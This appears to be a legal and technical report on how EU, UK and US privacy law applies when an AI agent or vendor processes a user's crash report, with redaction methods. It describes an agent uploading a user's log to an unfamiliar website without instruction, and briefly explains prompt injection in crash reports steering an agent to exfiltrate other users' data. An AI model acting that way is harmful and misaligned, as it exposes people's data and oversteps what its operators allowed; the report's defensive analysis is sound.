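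An agent's memory needs its own limits. The AEPD describes a range of designs, from a single store that holds everything to separate compartments for each kind of work, each case and each user. At a minimum, it wants memory from different kinds of work kept apart, so that a password supplied for one purpose isn't available for another. In its example, a customer service agent remembers earlier customers' cases, and a later customer who asks the right questions might be able to extract details of those cases.

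The developer could keep everything about Ana's crash in a separate compartment, delete it when the case closes, and allow only general lessons into shared memory. It could also turn the agent's memory off. The AEPD points out that this is different from prompting the agent to ignore what it has stored. Such a prompt would leave Ana's data in place.

Logs of the agent's work are harder to handle, because without a record of which sources the agent read and which services it called, the developer can't tell Ana who received her data. But a log that contains every prompt is another copy of her report. The AEPD's solution is to use a zero-retention policy to keep the content out of the model provider's logs, and to let the organisation keep its own log for each kind of work. The developer could reduce the risk further by recording which lines the agent read without copying them.

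### The Rule of 2

As a minimum safeguard, the AEPD recommends the "Rule of 2", which began in 2021 as a security rule for web browsers and which others later adapted for agents. An agent shouldn't combine all three of these without further safeguards:

- It processes input that the organisation doesn't control.
- It can access sensitive information.
- It can take actions automatically, inside or outside the organisation.

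The agent in Ana's case does all three. It reads crash reports that anyone who installs the app can send, it has access to a log store full of personal data, and it can search the web and change code.

The first condition matters because an attacker can put text in a report that the model treats as an instruction (prompt injection). The engineer may never see the text, for instance if it is deep in a log, but the agent reads it. The agent already has access to the log store, so an attacker without that access could use the text to make the agent collect other users' data and send it elsewhere.

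The developer can satisfy the rule by removing any one of the three. Controlling the input is difficult because crash reports come from other people's computers. The developer could require an engineer to approve every action, but the AEPD warns that people come to trust automated systems too readily, and an engineer who has approved fifty harmless searches may not read the next one. The most reliable option is probably to remove access to personal data by giving the agent only a cleaned stack trace and the source code. That will be enough for many crashes, and an engineer can handle the rest.

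The rule is mainly about security. An agent can comply with it and still collect more data than it needs, so the AEPD treats the rule only as a starting point.

### The UK regulator's view

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published a report on agents in January 2026. The report carries less weight than formal guidance because the ICO explicitly says it isn't intended as guidance, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection*.

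The two regulators largely agree. Both think the risks depend on how an organisation designs and configures an agent, and both worry about staff who set up agents without telling anyone responsible for data protection. The AEPD offers a long list of technical controls, while the ICO report's chapter *Data protection and privacy risks* focuses more on how organisations define the purpose. It warns that they may set overly broad purposes to cover anything an agent might do. A coding agent would have a reason to open almost any file if the purpose were "improve the app", but only a few if it were "find the cause of this crash".

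The ICO also says that organisations shouldn't give agents access to information "just because it might be useful in the future". The companies and experts it consulted disagreed. Some wanted people to choose in advance what an agent may see for a particular purpose, perhaps allowing more once it has proved reliable. Others preferred to give agents wide access from the start, because context helps them perform better.

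Debugging is a good test of this disagreement because the cause of a crash is often somewhere nobody thought to look, so an engineer can't list every relevant log in advance. That is a reason to let the agent ask for more data rather than give it everything at the beginning. The ICO mentions agents that request permission before they access certain personal information. For Ana's crash, the agent could start with the stack trace and explain why it needs the log, and the engineer could then release the relevant lines.

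The ICO seems more worried than the AEPD that an agent could change the purpose on its own. It thinks future agents may seek out new personal information, or reuse data that an organisation collected for something else. This is compatible with the AEPD's view that using an agent isn't a purpose in itself, because an agent with a loosely defined task can still use data for purposes the developer never had.

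### Did anyone instruct the transfer?

Nobody at the developer asked the agent to upload Ana's log to the decoding website. The developer might therefore argue that it never decided to send the log there.

A controller can't easily avoid responsibility for what its agent does with personal data. The developer chose to use the agent, gave it a task and let it access the web. The ICO says that agents aren't legal entities and that organisations remain responsible for how they use personal information, even if they try to blame the agent. The AEPD traces an agent's access to data back to its design, its configuration or someone's prompt, and considers that merely choosing the agent gives a controller some part in its design.

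The question is harder if a processor is involved, because a processor needs documented instructions. If the agent runs on the AI vendor's servers, the vendor could argue that "find the cause and fix it", with web access switched on, was the instruction, and that the upload was one way to carry it out. This is a fair argument for a tool that the developer itself connected, because controllers don't have to dictate every technical detail.

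The vendor's position is much weaker when the recipient is a website that neither company had heard of. The developer decides who may see the data, and a general permission to browse the web doesn't specify a recipient. The vendor's position is weaker still if it added the tool by default, because the developer may not have known the tool existed. If the agent got around a restriction that the developer had set, it is hard to say that anyone instructed the transfer, and the upload looks more like a security failure.

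If Ana uses the app at work, the developer must follow her employer's instructions, and the decoding website isn't on the employer's list of approved suppliers. The developer's settings can't turn the agent's choice into an instruction from the employer. The developer has probably broken its contract and may count as a controller for that transfer.

Guo and colleagues label many of the leaks in their experiment as violations of Article 29, which forbids processors, and people working for a controller or processor, from using data without the controller's instructions. But a language model checked those labels against the legal text, so they are weak evidence of how a court would rule.

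A developer can avoid most of this uncertainty by writing down which tools the agent may call, what it may send to each and which company operates each one. A call within those limits is then clearly covered by instructions, and the software can block any other call. The AEPD already expects controllers to document data flows and third parties' roles.

### When an agent exposes less than an engineer

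So far, the agent has compared poorly with a single model call with a fixed input. But many developers would otherwise give the job to an engineer who can read any user's logs, copy them to a laptop and recognise a neighbour's name.

The AEPD argues that a well-designed agent can protect people better than manual work does. The agent can use sensitive data without showing it to staff, and if a person has to approve something, it can give them an anonymised version. Small models can remove unnecessary details between steps.

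Another of the AEPD's examples is checking whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. Asking the organiser about one name exposes less data than downloading the whole list, whether a person or an agent does it. A developer could build the same idea into its log search, so that a search for how many other computers had Ana's error would return a number and no log lines. Engineers would probably find such a tool too restrictive for everyday work and ask for full access, but a developer can give an agent only this tool.

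The experiments don't contradict this, because they compare agents with one another, not with people doing the same tasks. Engineers also paste too much into tickets, and the experiments don't show that agents do it more often.

Still, the benefit depends on a setup that takes effort to build. Even if no engineer sees Ana's log, an outside vendor may receive it, so the case for using an agent is strongest when it runs on the developer's own servers and has only a few narrow tools. An agent that uses an engineer's login can reach everything the engineer can, and can read far more of it in the same time.

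## How does the answer differ in the United Kingdom and the United States?

If Ana lived in London, most of the law on her crash report would be the same, because the UK kept the GDPR as the UK GDPR when it left the EU. But since February 2026 the UK has had its own rules on using data for new purposes. If she lived in San Francisco, several laws would apply. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, acts against companies that break their privacy promises. California's privacy regulations limit the use of her data based on what she would reasonably expect, and the state's wiretapping law might let her sue an AI vendor that received her report.

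### The UK's rules on new purposes

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the compatibility test in Article 6(4) of the UK GDPR with a new Article 8A. The Commencement No. 6 Regulations 2026 brought this change into force on February 5, 2026.

Article 8A keeps the five factors almost unchanged, but it adds a list of new purposes that count as compatible without anyone having to weigh them:

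- a specific purpose to which the person has consented
- scientific or historical research, archiving in the public interest, and statistics, all subject to safeguards
- making sure that the processing complies with the data protection principles, or demonstrating that it does
- the purposes in a new Annex 2
- safeguarding certain public interests, where another law authorises the processing

The ICO's *Principle (b): Purpose limitation* lists the purposes in Annex 2, which include responding to emergencies, detecting crime, collecting taxes and complying with legal obligations. The list does not include debugging or AI training. Ministers can add purposes with Parliament's approval, but only to safeguard specified public interests. Those include important economic interests, so a future government could try to add AI development.

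The item on data protection principles might allow a developer to use old reports to fix some bugs. Security is one of the principles, so a developer could argue that it needs the reports to fix a fault that shows users' notes to strangers. That argument wouldn't cover an ordinary crash like Ana's.

The Act also settles two questions that remain open in the EU. A compatible purpose still needs its own legal basis, because the new Article 5(3) states that compatibility alone doesn't make processing lawful. A developer that collected a report on the basis of consent also can't use the five factors to justify a new purpose. It needs fresh consent unless it is ensuring or demonstrating compliance with the data protection principles, or it can't reasonably be expected to get consent and the new purpose falls under Annex 2 or an authorised public interest. According to the ICO's *What does data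 protection law say about the compatible reuse of personal information?*, the research and statistics route isn't available for data collected on consent either.

The four uses would probably come out as follows.

| | Developer relied on Ana's consent | Developer relied on legitimate interests |
|---|---|---|
| **A: finding the cause of one crash** | Same purpose, so Article 8A doesn't apply | Same purpose, so Article 8A doesn't apply |
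| **B: sorting all reports by cause** | Needs fresh consent, unless the first request covered it | Probably compatible |
| **C: keeping reports as test cases for the developer's own AI tool** | Needs fresh consent | Doubtful |
| **D: the vendor training a general model** | Needs fresh consent | Probably incompatible, unless it counts as research |

Use A is slightly easier to justify in the UK than in the EU. If an organisation gives people no privacy information because its purpose is obvious to them, the ICO treats that obvious purpose as the specified one. A dialog box that appears after a crash has a fairly obvious purpose. The Act also relaxed the UK's version of the cookie rule. Schedule 12 of the Act lists preventing or detecting technical faults in a service the user requested as an example of access that can be strictly necessary and therefore exempt from consent. The developer would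 still have to show that it needed all 200 lines of Ana's log.

For Use D, the developer has to apply these rules before the vendor trains anything, because handing over the report for training is a new use. If the developer relied on legitimate interests, it would have to weigh the five factors. The ICO considers a purpose likely to be incompatible if it is very different from the original, unexpected or unjustifiably harmful. Its example is a doctor who gives a list of patients to a spouse's travel agency so the agency can offer them holiday deals. Training a model on crash reports is less intrusive, but it differs just as much from the purpose people gave their data for.

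The research exception is the vendor's best argument. The Act's explanatory notes confirm that scientific research can be commercial and privately funded if it can reasonably be described as scientific. Freeths' *ICO consults on updated guidance for research, archiving and statistical purposes* reports that the regulator's draft guidance also covers work outside universities if it genuinely aims at new knowledge and doesn't only support operational decisions. A published experiment on whether models can learn to diagnose crashes might qualify. Adding crash reports to the training data for the vendor's next product probably wouldn't, though the line could be hard to draw if the vendor also publishes research.

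Under the rule on consent, a developer that asks Ana for permission has less freedom afterwards than one that relies on legitimate interests. Parliament presumably wanted to protect the choice people make when they consent, which is reasonable, but the rule gives developers a reason not to ask for consent. It also protects Ana better than Ben. He never consented, so the developer can only have collected the lines about him on another basis, and it can still apply the five factors to them, though the separate ban on using health data still protects him.

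### What the FTC treats as a broken promise

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, so a developer has to keep to what it tells people. Section 5 doesn't require the developer to have a legal basis or to state a purpose.

In January 2024, the FTC warned companies that sell access to AI models that they could be liable for breaking a promise not to train on customers' data, whether they made it in a contract, an advertisement or an online marketplace. Leaving out an important fact, or hiding it behind links or in fine print, could also be deceptive. The agency pointed out that it had made companies delete models built with unlawfully obtained data.

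In February 2024, the FTC said that it may be unfair or deceptive for a company to start sharing people's data or using it for AI training and tell them only through a quiet, retroactive amendment to its privacy policy. It cited a 2004 case against Gateway Learning and a 2023 case against a genetic testing company. Both companies had loosened their rules on sharing data that customers had already given them.

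FTC staff wrote these posts under a previous chair, Lina Khan, and such posts don't have the force of law. Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan's Thoughts on AI* reports that the agency later removed at least three other AI posts from that period. But the February post was still on the FTC's website in May 2026, and the January post was still there in July. More importantly, the current leadership has brought a case on the same theory.

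In March 2026, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating service OkCupid and its affiliate Match. The agency alleged that OkCupid had given another company access to nearly three million users' photos, along with location and other data, without contractual limits on their use. OkCupid's privacy policy allowed sharing with service providers, business partners and affiliates, and promised users notice and a chance to opt out of any other sharing. The recipient was not a service provider, business partner or affiliate. Inside Privacy's *FTC Alleges OkCupid Data Sharing Amounted to a Deceptive Practice* identifies it as Clarifai, an AI company in which an OkCupid founder had invested. Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) describes the case as the first privacy action under Section 5 since Andrew Ferguson became chair.

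The proposed order mainly prohibits OkCupid and Match from misrepresenting what they do with personal data, including their purpose for disclosing it. The FTC announced no fine. It alleges that the companies had concealed the sharing since September 2014, more than a decade before the proposed order.

For Use A, the result depends on the developer's wording. If its privacy policy says it uses service providers, sending Ana's report to a vendor that only looks for the bug breaks no promise. If the policy says "we never share your crash reports", the same transfer could be deceptive. The GDPR doesn't class a processor as a third party, but an ordinary reader of the policy wouldn't know that.

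Use D is much harder to defend, because "to help us fix this problem" tells Ana what the report is for. A developer that quietly changed its privacy policy after collecting her report would be doing what the February post describes. But a developer that prominently told users from the start that an AI company would train on their reports would have a good defence. Under the GDPR, it would still need a legal basis and have to show that it needed the data.

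Ferguson has also compared agents to tools and rejected the idea that a company can blame the tool for what it does (Zweifel-Keegan, *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, October 2026). A developer whose agent uploads Ana's log to an unfamiliar website therefore shouldn't expect to escape Section 5 by saying that nobody told the agent to do it. The FTC has reportedly opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR that covers how they handle consumer data. However, Ana can't sue under Section 5 herself, so she would depend on the FTC to pursue the case.

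### What a Californian would reasonably expect

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) is closer to the GDPR. It applies to businesses with annual revenue above roughly $26 million, and to some smaller ones that trade heavily in personal data, so the developer of a small notes app may be exempt. Under section 7002 of its regulations, a business may use personal data only for purposes that the person reasonably expects, or for other disclosed purposes that are compatible with the context in which it collected the data. It needs consent for any other purpose.

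Ana's expectations would depend on factors including her relationship with the business, the type of data, how clearly the business explained itself, and how apparent it was that other companies were involved. The last factor is a problem for the developer even in Use A, because "help us fix this problem" doesn't suggest that an AI vendor is involved.

Under the regulations, for example, there is a strong link between providing a service that someone requested and using their data to repair errors in that service. There is a weak link between providing cloud storage and developing an unrelated facial recognition product. Use A closely resembles the first example, and Use D resembles the second. The business must also use no more data than it reasonably needs, so the lines about Ben would be as hard to justify in California as in the EU.

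A "service provider" is roughly California's equivalent of a processor. Its contract must state the specific purposes for which it receives the data, and a general reference to the whole agreement isn't enough. A vendor without such a contract is a third party. If the developer gets something valuable from that vendor in return for the data, such as a discount, the transfer may count as a sale, which Ana has the right to opt out of.

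California gives service providers more freedom than the EU to improve their services with customer data. Section 7050 lets them use a customer's data internally to build or improve the service they provide to that customer, even if the contract doesn't mention it, so long as they don't use the data to perform services for someone else. In one example, an e-mail marketing company may study how people respond to one client's messages and offer the improved service to all its clients, but it may not use that client's mailing list to send another client's messages.

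An AI vendor could argue that Use D is the same thing, because it learns from Ana's report and offers everyone a better model. The argument is plausible for a debugging service that learns which kinds of error tend to have the same cause. It is weaker for a general model, which may be a new product rather than an improvement to the service the developer bought. A model can also memorise parts of its training data. If the model repeated Ana's note to another customer, that would be much closer to reusing the mailing list. The regulations don't settle the point, so a developer that doesn't want the vendor to train on its data should rule that out in the contract.

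California's privacy agency and attorney general enforce these rules. Individuals can sue under the CCPA only over certain data breaches, which helps explain why their lawyers turned to a much older law.

### How a wiretapping law came to cover AI vendors

California passed its Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA) in 1967 to stop people from tapping telephones. Section 631(a) prohibits, among other things, reading a message in transit without the consent of everyone involved, using information learned that way, and helping someone else do either. People can claim $5,000 for each violation, so a class action over a widely used service can involve very large sums.

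A party to a conversation can't eavesdrop on it, so if Ana sends a report to the developer, the developer isn't eavesdropping. Courts have applied two tests to decide whether a vendor that receives the report on the developer's behalf is a third party. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes an "extension" test, under which a vendor that works like its customer's tape recorder isn't a third party. Under the "capability" test, the vendor is a third party if it is able to use the communication for its own purposes.

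In *Ambriz v. Google*, the plaintiffs had phoned the customer service lines of companies that used Google Cloud Contact Center AI. ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025) explains that this product provides a virtual agent that can talk to callers or support a human agent during the call. One plaintiff, Misael Ambriz, had called Verizon. A federal court in California dismissed his first complaint in 2024 but let him try again (*Order Granting Motion to Dismiss*).

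Google argued that its software was the modern equivalent of a tape recorder. On February 10, 2025, the court refused to dismiss the amended case. Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025) explains that the court adopted the capability test from an earlier decision, *Javier v. Assurance IQ*. The *Javier* court reasoned that Section 631(a) already has a separate clause about using intercepted information, so courts shouldn't require use under the other clauses as well. FBT Gibbons' *CIPA Litigation and the "Technological Capability" to Violate California's Privacy Laws* notes that the surviving claims included wiretapping and trying to learn the contents of a call in transit. The ruling allowed the case to continue but did not decide whether Google had broken the law.

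Several later rulings went the same way. In August 2025, a judge allowed a claim to proceed against ConverseNow, whose AI answers restaurants' phones. According to Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025), the plaintiff had ordered a pizza from Domino's and alleged that her name, address and card details went through ConverseNow's servers. National Law Review reports that in 2026 a court applied the capability test to OpenX, an advertising technology company that had called itself an extension of the websites it served. Holland & Knight (2026) describes a similar ruling in May on Invoca, which analyses phone calls for businesses. The court adopted what it called the "mere capability" approach, although the plaintiffs had also alleged that Invoca used the data for itself.

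Defendants have done better once a case reaches the evidence. In *Gutierrez v. Converse*, a woman sued over a chat feature on the shoe company's website that an outside vendor ran. In July 2025, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled against her. According to Fisher Phillips' *Federal Appeals Court Hands Out Win in Website Chat Wiretap Case*, nothing proved that the vendor had read her messages or tried to, and the ability to read them wasn't enough. The court was deciding whether anyone had read the messages. The capability test addresses a separate question, whether a vendor counts as an outsider, and a plaintiff may need to win on both.

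Mayer Brown (2025) reports that the defence won an earlier case against Prudential, in which the outside company hadn't accessed the communications in transit. In October 2025, a judge ruled for an eating disorder clinic that had put another company's tracking code on its website. Inside Class Actions' *California Court Grants Summary Judgment for Defendant* (2025) reports that the judge called the law "a total mess" and urged California's legislature to modernise it. Ten days later, the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim about the security company Avast's browser extension. According to Inside Class Actions' *Ninth Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Wiretap Claims Based on Party Exception* (2025), the plaintiffs hadn't adequately alleged that the extension's owner was an outsider to their communications with search engines.

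*The Collapse of Capability Theory* (2025) argues that another Ninth Circuit decision, *Popa v. Microsoft*, undercuts *Ambriz*. Ashley Popa had sued over Microsoft software that recorded her visit to a pet supply website, and the court held in August 2025 that she hadn't suffered the concrete harm a federal lawsuit requires. "Collapse" overstates the effect, since courts have kept applying the capability test and the *Popa* court didn't address who counts as an outsider. But session recordings are a common kind of diagnostic data, and someone whose recording shows only the pet food they looked at may now struggle to sue in federal court. A log that quotes a note about a medical appointment is more sensitive and could support a stronger claim.

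In early 2026, Crowell's *New Year, Same CIPA Uncertainty* reported that the appeals courts had not yet given clear guidance. The legislature has since helped defendants a little with a bill, signed by the governor in the autumn, that stops private suits under one provision of the law (Law360, *Calif. Gov. Pushes For More In Signing Bill Limiting CIPA Suits*). Duane Morris' *Pixel Tracking Lawsuits Under CIPA Restricted by Passage of California SB 690* identifies that provision as section 638.51, which covers devices that record who is communicating with whom. But the suits over AI vendors mostly use section 631, and they continue. Bleicher and Landis (2026), in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*, discuss three recent ones, including a case against the voice AI company SoundHound.

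### What the vendor can do and what it does

Under the GDPR, a vendor that follows the developer's instructions is a processor, even if its engineers could technically misuse the data. The capability test gives those instructions much less weight. This is sensible in that a caller can't see the contract between a business and its vendor and can rarely prove secret use before a lawsuit begins. But almost any company that stores readable data could use it for something else, so a test based on technical ability alone would not distinguish vendors that keep their promises from those that don't.

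Take two ways in which the developer of Ana's app might arrange things.

In the first, the app sends her report directly to the AI vendor when she clicks Send. The contract says that the vendor may use reports only to diagnose crashes, may not train on them without the developer's written permission, and must delete them after 30 days. The developer hasn't given permission. Under the GDPR, the vendor is a processor and this is an ordinary contract for Use A. In California, Ana's lawyers could argue that the vendor received her message in transit and was able to train on it, citing the clause about permission as evidence of that ability. A court that follows *Ambriz* might let the case proceed. The developer could reply that Ana agreed to send the report, but she agreed to send it to "us", and the two sides would dispute whether that includes the vendor.

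In the second arrangement, the report goes to the developer's own server. The developer sends a batch of stored reports to the vendor every night, and the contract lets the vendor train its general model on them. This is Use D, so it fails the GDPR's compatibility test and the vendor is a controller for the training. But the vendor did not handle Ana's message while it was in transit to the developer. On the reasoning in the Prudential case, a wiretapping claim would probably fail, even though the vendor uses her report for its own purposes. She would have to rely on the FTC or California's privacy regulators to take up the case.

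A developer with users in both countries can't rely on a contract written for one of them. The safest design is for the developer to receive the report first, remove what the vendor doesn't need, and run the model where the vendor can't read or keep the data. Without access, the vendor lacks the capability to use the data, which a court might otherwise consider, and it can't exceed its instructions.

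## Does removing identifying details solve the problem?

An engineer rarely needs Ana's e-mail address or the note about Ben to fix her crash. The developer could redact the report by removing or replacing such details before an AI vendor receives it. If nobody could then connect the report with a person by any reasonable means, it would be anonymous and the GDPR would no longer apply to it.

Most redaction achieves less than that. If the developer replaces Ana's e-mail address with `USER_1` and keeps a table showing who `USER_1` is, her report becomes pseudonymised data, which can be tied to a person only with additional information kept separately. The developer can still identify her, but the vendor may not be able to. In September 2025, the CJEU ruled on a similar arrangement in *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P).

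### Coded comments about a failed bank

The Single Resolution Board (SRB) is the EU agency that deals with failing banks. After it intervened in Banco Popular Español in June 2017, it hired the consultancy Deloitte to assess whether the bank's shareholders and creditors would have done better in ordinary insolvency proceedings. According to a case note by Chiara (2025), Deloitte delivered its valuation in June 2018, and the SRB announced a preliminary decision on compensation that August.

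The SRB invited the people affected to comment. They registered with proof of who they were and what they had owned, then commented on a separate form. The SRB sent Deloitte 1,104 comments about the valuation, each marked with a code instead of a name. Deloitte never received the registration database that linked the codes to people, according to Baker Botts' *CJEU clarifies requirements and definition of pseudonymisation*.

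Several participants complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reprimanded the SRB. The General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, annulled that decision in 2023 because the EDPS hadn't shown that Deloitte could identify who had written the comments. The CJEU set the General Court's judgment aside and sent the case back.

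The CJEU held that an opinion relates to the person who expresses it, so the EDPS didn't have to analyse each comment to show that it related to its author. If Ana's crash dialog had a comment box and she typed "this keeps happening and I'm fed up", that sentence would relate to her even without her name.

Whether she is identifiable is a separate question, and the answer can differ between companies. The comments were personal data for the SRB, which held the database. They would not be personal data for Deloitte if it couldn't undo the coding or identify the authors in some other way, such as by comparing the comments with other information.

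Data can be personal even if the recipient hasn't identified anyone. It is enough that the recipient has a means of identifying someone that it, or someone else, is reasonably likely to use. The CJEU explained this in *Breyer* (2016), a case about website visitors' IP addresses. A method doesn't count if the law forbids it or if it would take so much time, money and work that the risk of identification is insignificant. But a website operator holds personal data if it can legally have an internet provider identify a visitor, even if the operator itself sees only the IP address. Ana's IP address could therefore be personal data for an AI vendor too.

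### What the ruling means for Ana's report

An AI vendor that receives `USER_1`, a stack trace and an error code is in much the same position as Deloitte, unless its agent can look up `USER_1` in the developer's customer database. Redacting the ticket also achieves little if the agent can open the original report. A name left in a file path would identify Ana too, and an exact crash time might if the vendor holds other records of her activity.

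The developer must still disclose the vendor. The SRB had argued that Deloitte hadn't received personal data, but the CJEU assessed the duty to disclose recipients from the controller's viewpoint at the time of collection. De Bandt's *The EU Court of Justice clarifies the notion of ‘personal data’* reads the judgment the same way. When the controller collects the data, it knows who the people are, and they need to know who will receive their data to decide whether to provide it. Altering the data later doesn't remove the controller's duty to have told them.

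The case concerned the data protection regulation for EU institutions, but the duty closely matches Article 13(1)(e) of the GDPR. Ana's developer should therefore list AI vendors as recipients even if it plans to replace every name before sending a report.

The developer also needs a legal basis for sending the report. National Law Review argues that when the sender relies on legitimate interests, the recipient's lack of any realistic way to identify people should count in favour of the transfer. That would help with Use A (finding the cause of one crash) but less with Use D. The vendor might be able to train its general model without holding personal data, but the developer can still identify Ana, so for the developer, handing over her report for training remains a new and incompatible purpose.

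Deleting the table usually isn't enough to make the report anonymous to the developer as well, because the original is still in its error tracker and an engineer could match the two versions using the time of the crash. The developer would also have to delete the original, or remove enough detail that nobody could match them.

### Two drafts from the EDPB and one from the Council

The EDPB issued draft guidelines on pseudonymisation (01/2025) in January 2025, before the judgment. They treat pseudonymised data as personal if the controller or someone else is reasonably likely to combine it with the additional information, even if different organisations hold them. Lewis Silkin's *Pseudonymisation* (2025) criticised the draft for not explaining what "reasonably likely" means in this situation.

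The draft is more useful as practical advice. Under it, a controller should decide who must be unable to identify people, a group called the pseudonymisation domain, and keep the additional information away from them. For Ana's report, the domain would include the AI vendor, its subprocessors and any agent that runs on the vendor's model.

After the judgment, the EDPB held an event for 115 participants from industry, campaign groups, universities, law firms and public bodies. The pseudonymisation guidelines were still a consultation version when the EDPB published its report on the event in February 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation* (2026).

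In July, the EDPB adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which would update an opinion from 2014. The draft's test is whether information relates to a person and whether that person is identifiable. PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3 part framework for ad data* explains that the same information can be personal data for an organisation that can identify the person and anonymous for one that can't. The consultation ended on October 30. Until the EDPB finishes both sets of guidelines, a developer would be wise to write down why it thinks a vendor can't identify anyone.

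The EU's governments also want to put some of this into the GDPR. In its Digital Omnibus proposal, the Commission wanted to change the definition of personal data in Article 4(1) so that information wouldn't be personal for one organisation merely because another could identify the person. The EDPB and the EDPS objected. The head of the EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", according to White.

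The Council's October 2026 position keeps the definition of personal data and adds wording on pseudonymisation and on when someone is identifiable. *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* (Tar, 2026) reported that a September draft would have treated pseudonymised data as non-personal for an organisation unable to identify the individual. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) describes the agreed text as a "relative definition of personal data" with a new article on pseudonymisation. These descriptions are compatible because the definition can stay the same while the new article explains how it applies to each organisation.

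*Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, welcomed the Council's decision in an earlier draft to drop the Commission's definition. The new article may bring back part of what the network objected to. Under a relative approach, a report can be protected while the developer holds it, unprotected when a vendor receives it, and protected again if the vendor passes it to a company that can identify Ana. She would have trouble enforcing her rights against the vendor.

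If the Council's position becomes law, it will probably change little for Ana's developer, which would still hold personal data as long as it can identify her. The vendor would benefit more.

### What each method does to the report

Here is a shortened version of Ana's report as her laptop sends it. The app crashes because its database code can't store the emoji at the end of her note.

```
email   ana@example.com
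ip      203.0.113.24
laptop  14-inch, 16 GB
trace   saveNote > encodeText > writeRow
log     open C:\Users\Ana\Notes\november.db
log     save note 4127: "Ben, fourth floor, Tuesday 🙂"
log     ERROR 22, note 4127 not saved: "Ben, fourth floor, Tuesday 🙂"
```

The simplest protection is to **collect only listed fields**. The developer lists what the app may send, such as the stack trace, the error number and the app's version, and the app leaves out everything else. The e-mail address never leaves Ana's laptop. The developer's server receives her IP address whenever the laptop connects, but doesn't have to store it.

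This method doesn't depend on recognising personal data, so it also works for details nobody thought of. Its weakness is that a permitted field may contain free text. If the list includes "error message" and a programmer put the note into that message, Ben's appointment is sent anyway. The developer has to change both the list and the code that writes the message.

**Pattern matching** searches the text for details with a recognisable shape. A rule for e-mail addresses looks for an @ sign between a name and a domain. A rule for Windows paths can replace whatever comes between `C:\Users\` and the next backslash. Such rules are fast, and a developer can see why a rule removed something. They would catch Ana's e-mail address, her IP address and the name in her file path.

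They wouldn't catch Ben's name, because it has no distinctive format. They can also remove harmless details. A version number such as 4.12.0.7 has the same format as an IP address, and an engineer may need it to find the bug.

**Trained name detectors** learn from text in which people have marked names, places, dates and other details. They use the surrounding words and the shape of the text, so one might recognise "Ben" as a person and "Tuesday" as a day. But logs contain few ordinary sentences, so a detector trained on news articles may do badly on them. It may also mistake Jackson, a widely used Java library, for a person.

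**Language-model detectors** can use more context. A model might recognise that "fourth floor, Tuesday" describes an appointment and flag the whole phrase for removal, even though it contains no name. *PRvL* (2025) argues that redaction needs this kind of language understanding and presents open-source models that an organisation can adapt for the task.

The developer has to run the detector itself or use a company it would trust with the original report, because asking an outside chatbot to remove the personal details from Ana's report gives the chatbot's vendor all of them. Having the model mark the details and ordinary software remove them is also safer, because a model that rewrites the whole report might change an error number.

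Once a detector has found the details, the developer can replace them with **consistent placeholders**, which give each detail the same label throughout a report. For example, `NOTE_1` means the same note on every line. If the AI answers that saving `NOTE_1` causes the crash, the developer's software can look up the label in its private table and restore the note's real number.

Each report should normally use new labels. If Ana were `USER_1` in every report she sent, the vendor could link them into one history, and a single missed detail could identify her in all of it. Use B (sorting all reports by cause) doesn't require permanent labels, because the developer can group crashes by stack trace and count the affected users on its own server.

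After these steps, the vendor would receive this:

```
trace   saveNote > encodeText > writeRow
log     open C:\Users\[USER_1]\Notes\november.db
log     save note [NOTE_1]: [TEXT_1: 28 characters, 1 emoji]
log     ERROR 22, note [NOTE_1] not saved: [TEXT_1]
```

The developer has replaced the whole note rather than just the name, because "[PERSON_1], fourth floor, Tuesday" would still describe somebody's appointment. The bracketed description keeps the one property needed for the repair.

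### Replacing the note with another that causes the same crash

In *Better Bug Reporting with Better Privacy* (2008), Miguel Castro, Manuel Costa and Jean-Philippe Martin of Microsoft Research proposed a more ambitious method, which sends developers a new input that makes the program fail in the same way as the user's input.

Their system replays the program on the user's computer and records each decision that depends on the input. For Ana's note, one decision might be whether the text is empty and another whether it contains a character that takes up four bytes. A program called a constraint solver then looks for a different input that leads to the same decisions. It might produce `xq🙂`, which contains nothing about Ben but makes the app follow the same path to the same crash.

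The conditions can reveal something about the original input, so the system estimates how much. A condition that half of all possible inputs satisfy reveals one bit. If the program fails only when the first byte is "B", 1 input in 256 satisfies the condition, which reveals eight bits. The user can see the estimate before deciding whether to send the report. On real errors in real programs, the replacement inputs revealed almost no private information.

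James Clause and Alessandro Orso extended the idea in *Camouflage* (2011). Following exactly the same path can force the replacement input to copy parts of the original, so their tool relaxes conditions that the failure doesn't depend on. In their tests, the replacement inputs shared no sensitive information with the originals.

These systems have to record or repeat what the program did, which is hard for a large app that depends on a network, precise timing or several tasks running at once. But the idea works for Use C (keeping reports as test cases), because the test needs only `xq🙂`, not Ben's appointment. An engineer could write such a test by hand after fixing the crash, or have an agent on the developer's own servers write it.

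### Running the model locally

The developer can also avoid using an AI vendor by downloading an open-weight model, one whose maker has published its trained parameters, and running it on the developer's own computers. No AI vendor then receives Ana's report, so the developer has no vendor's retention period to check or training clause to negotiate. If the model runs on Ana's laptop instead, the developer may need to receive only the diagnosis.

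"Local" should mean that the developer controls the computers the model runs on. If a model runs in a rented cloud account, the company that made it may have no access to it, but the cloud company still handles the data and is probably a processor. An agent built on a local model can still send data out through a web search or another tool.

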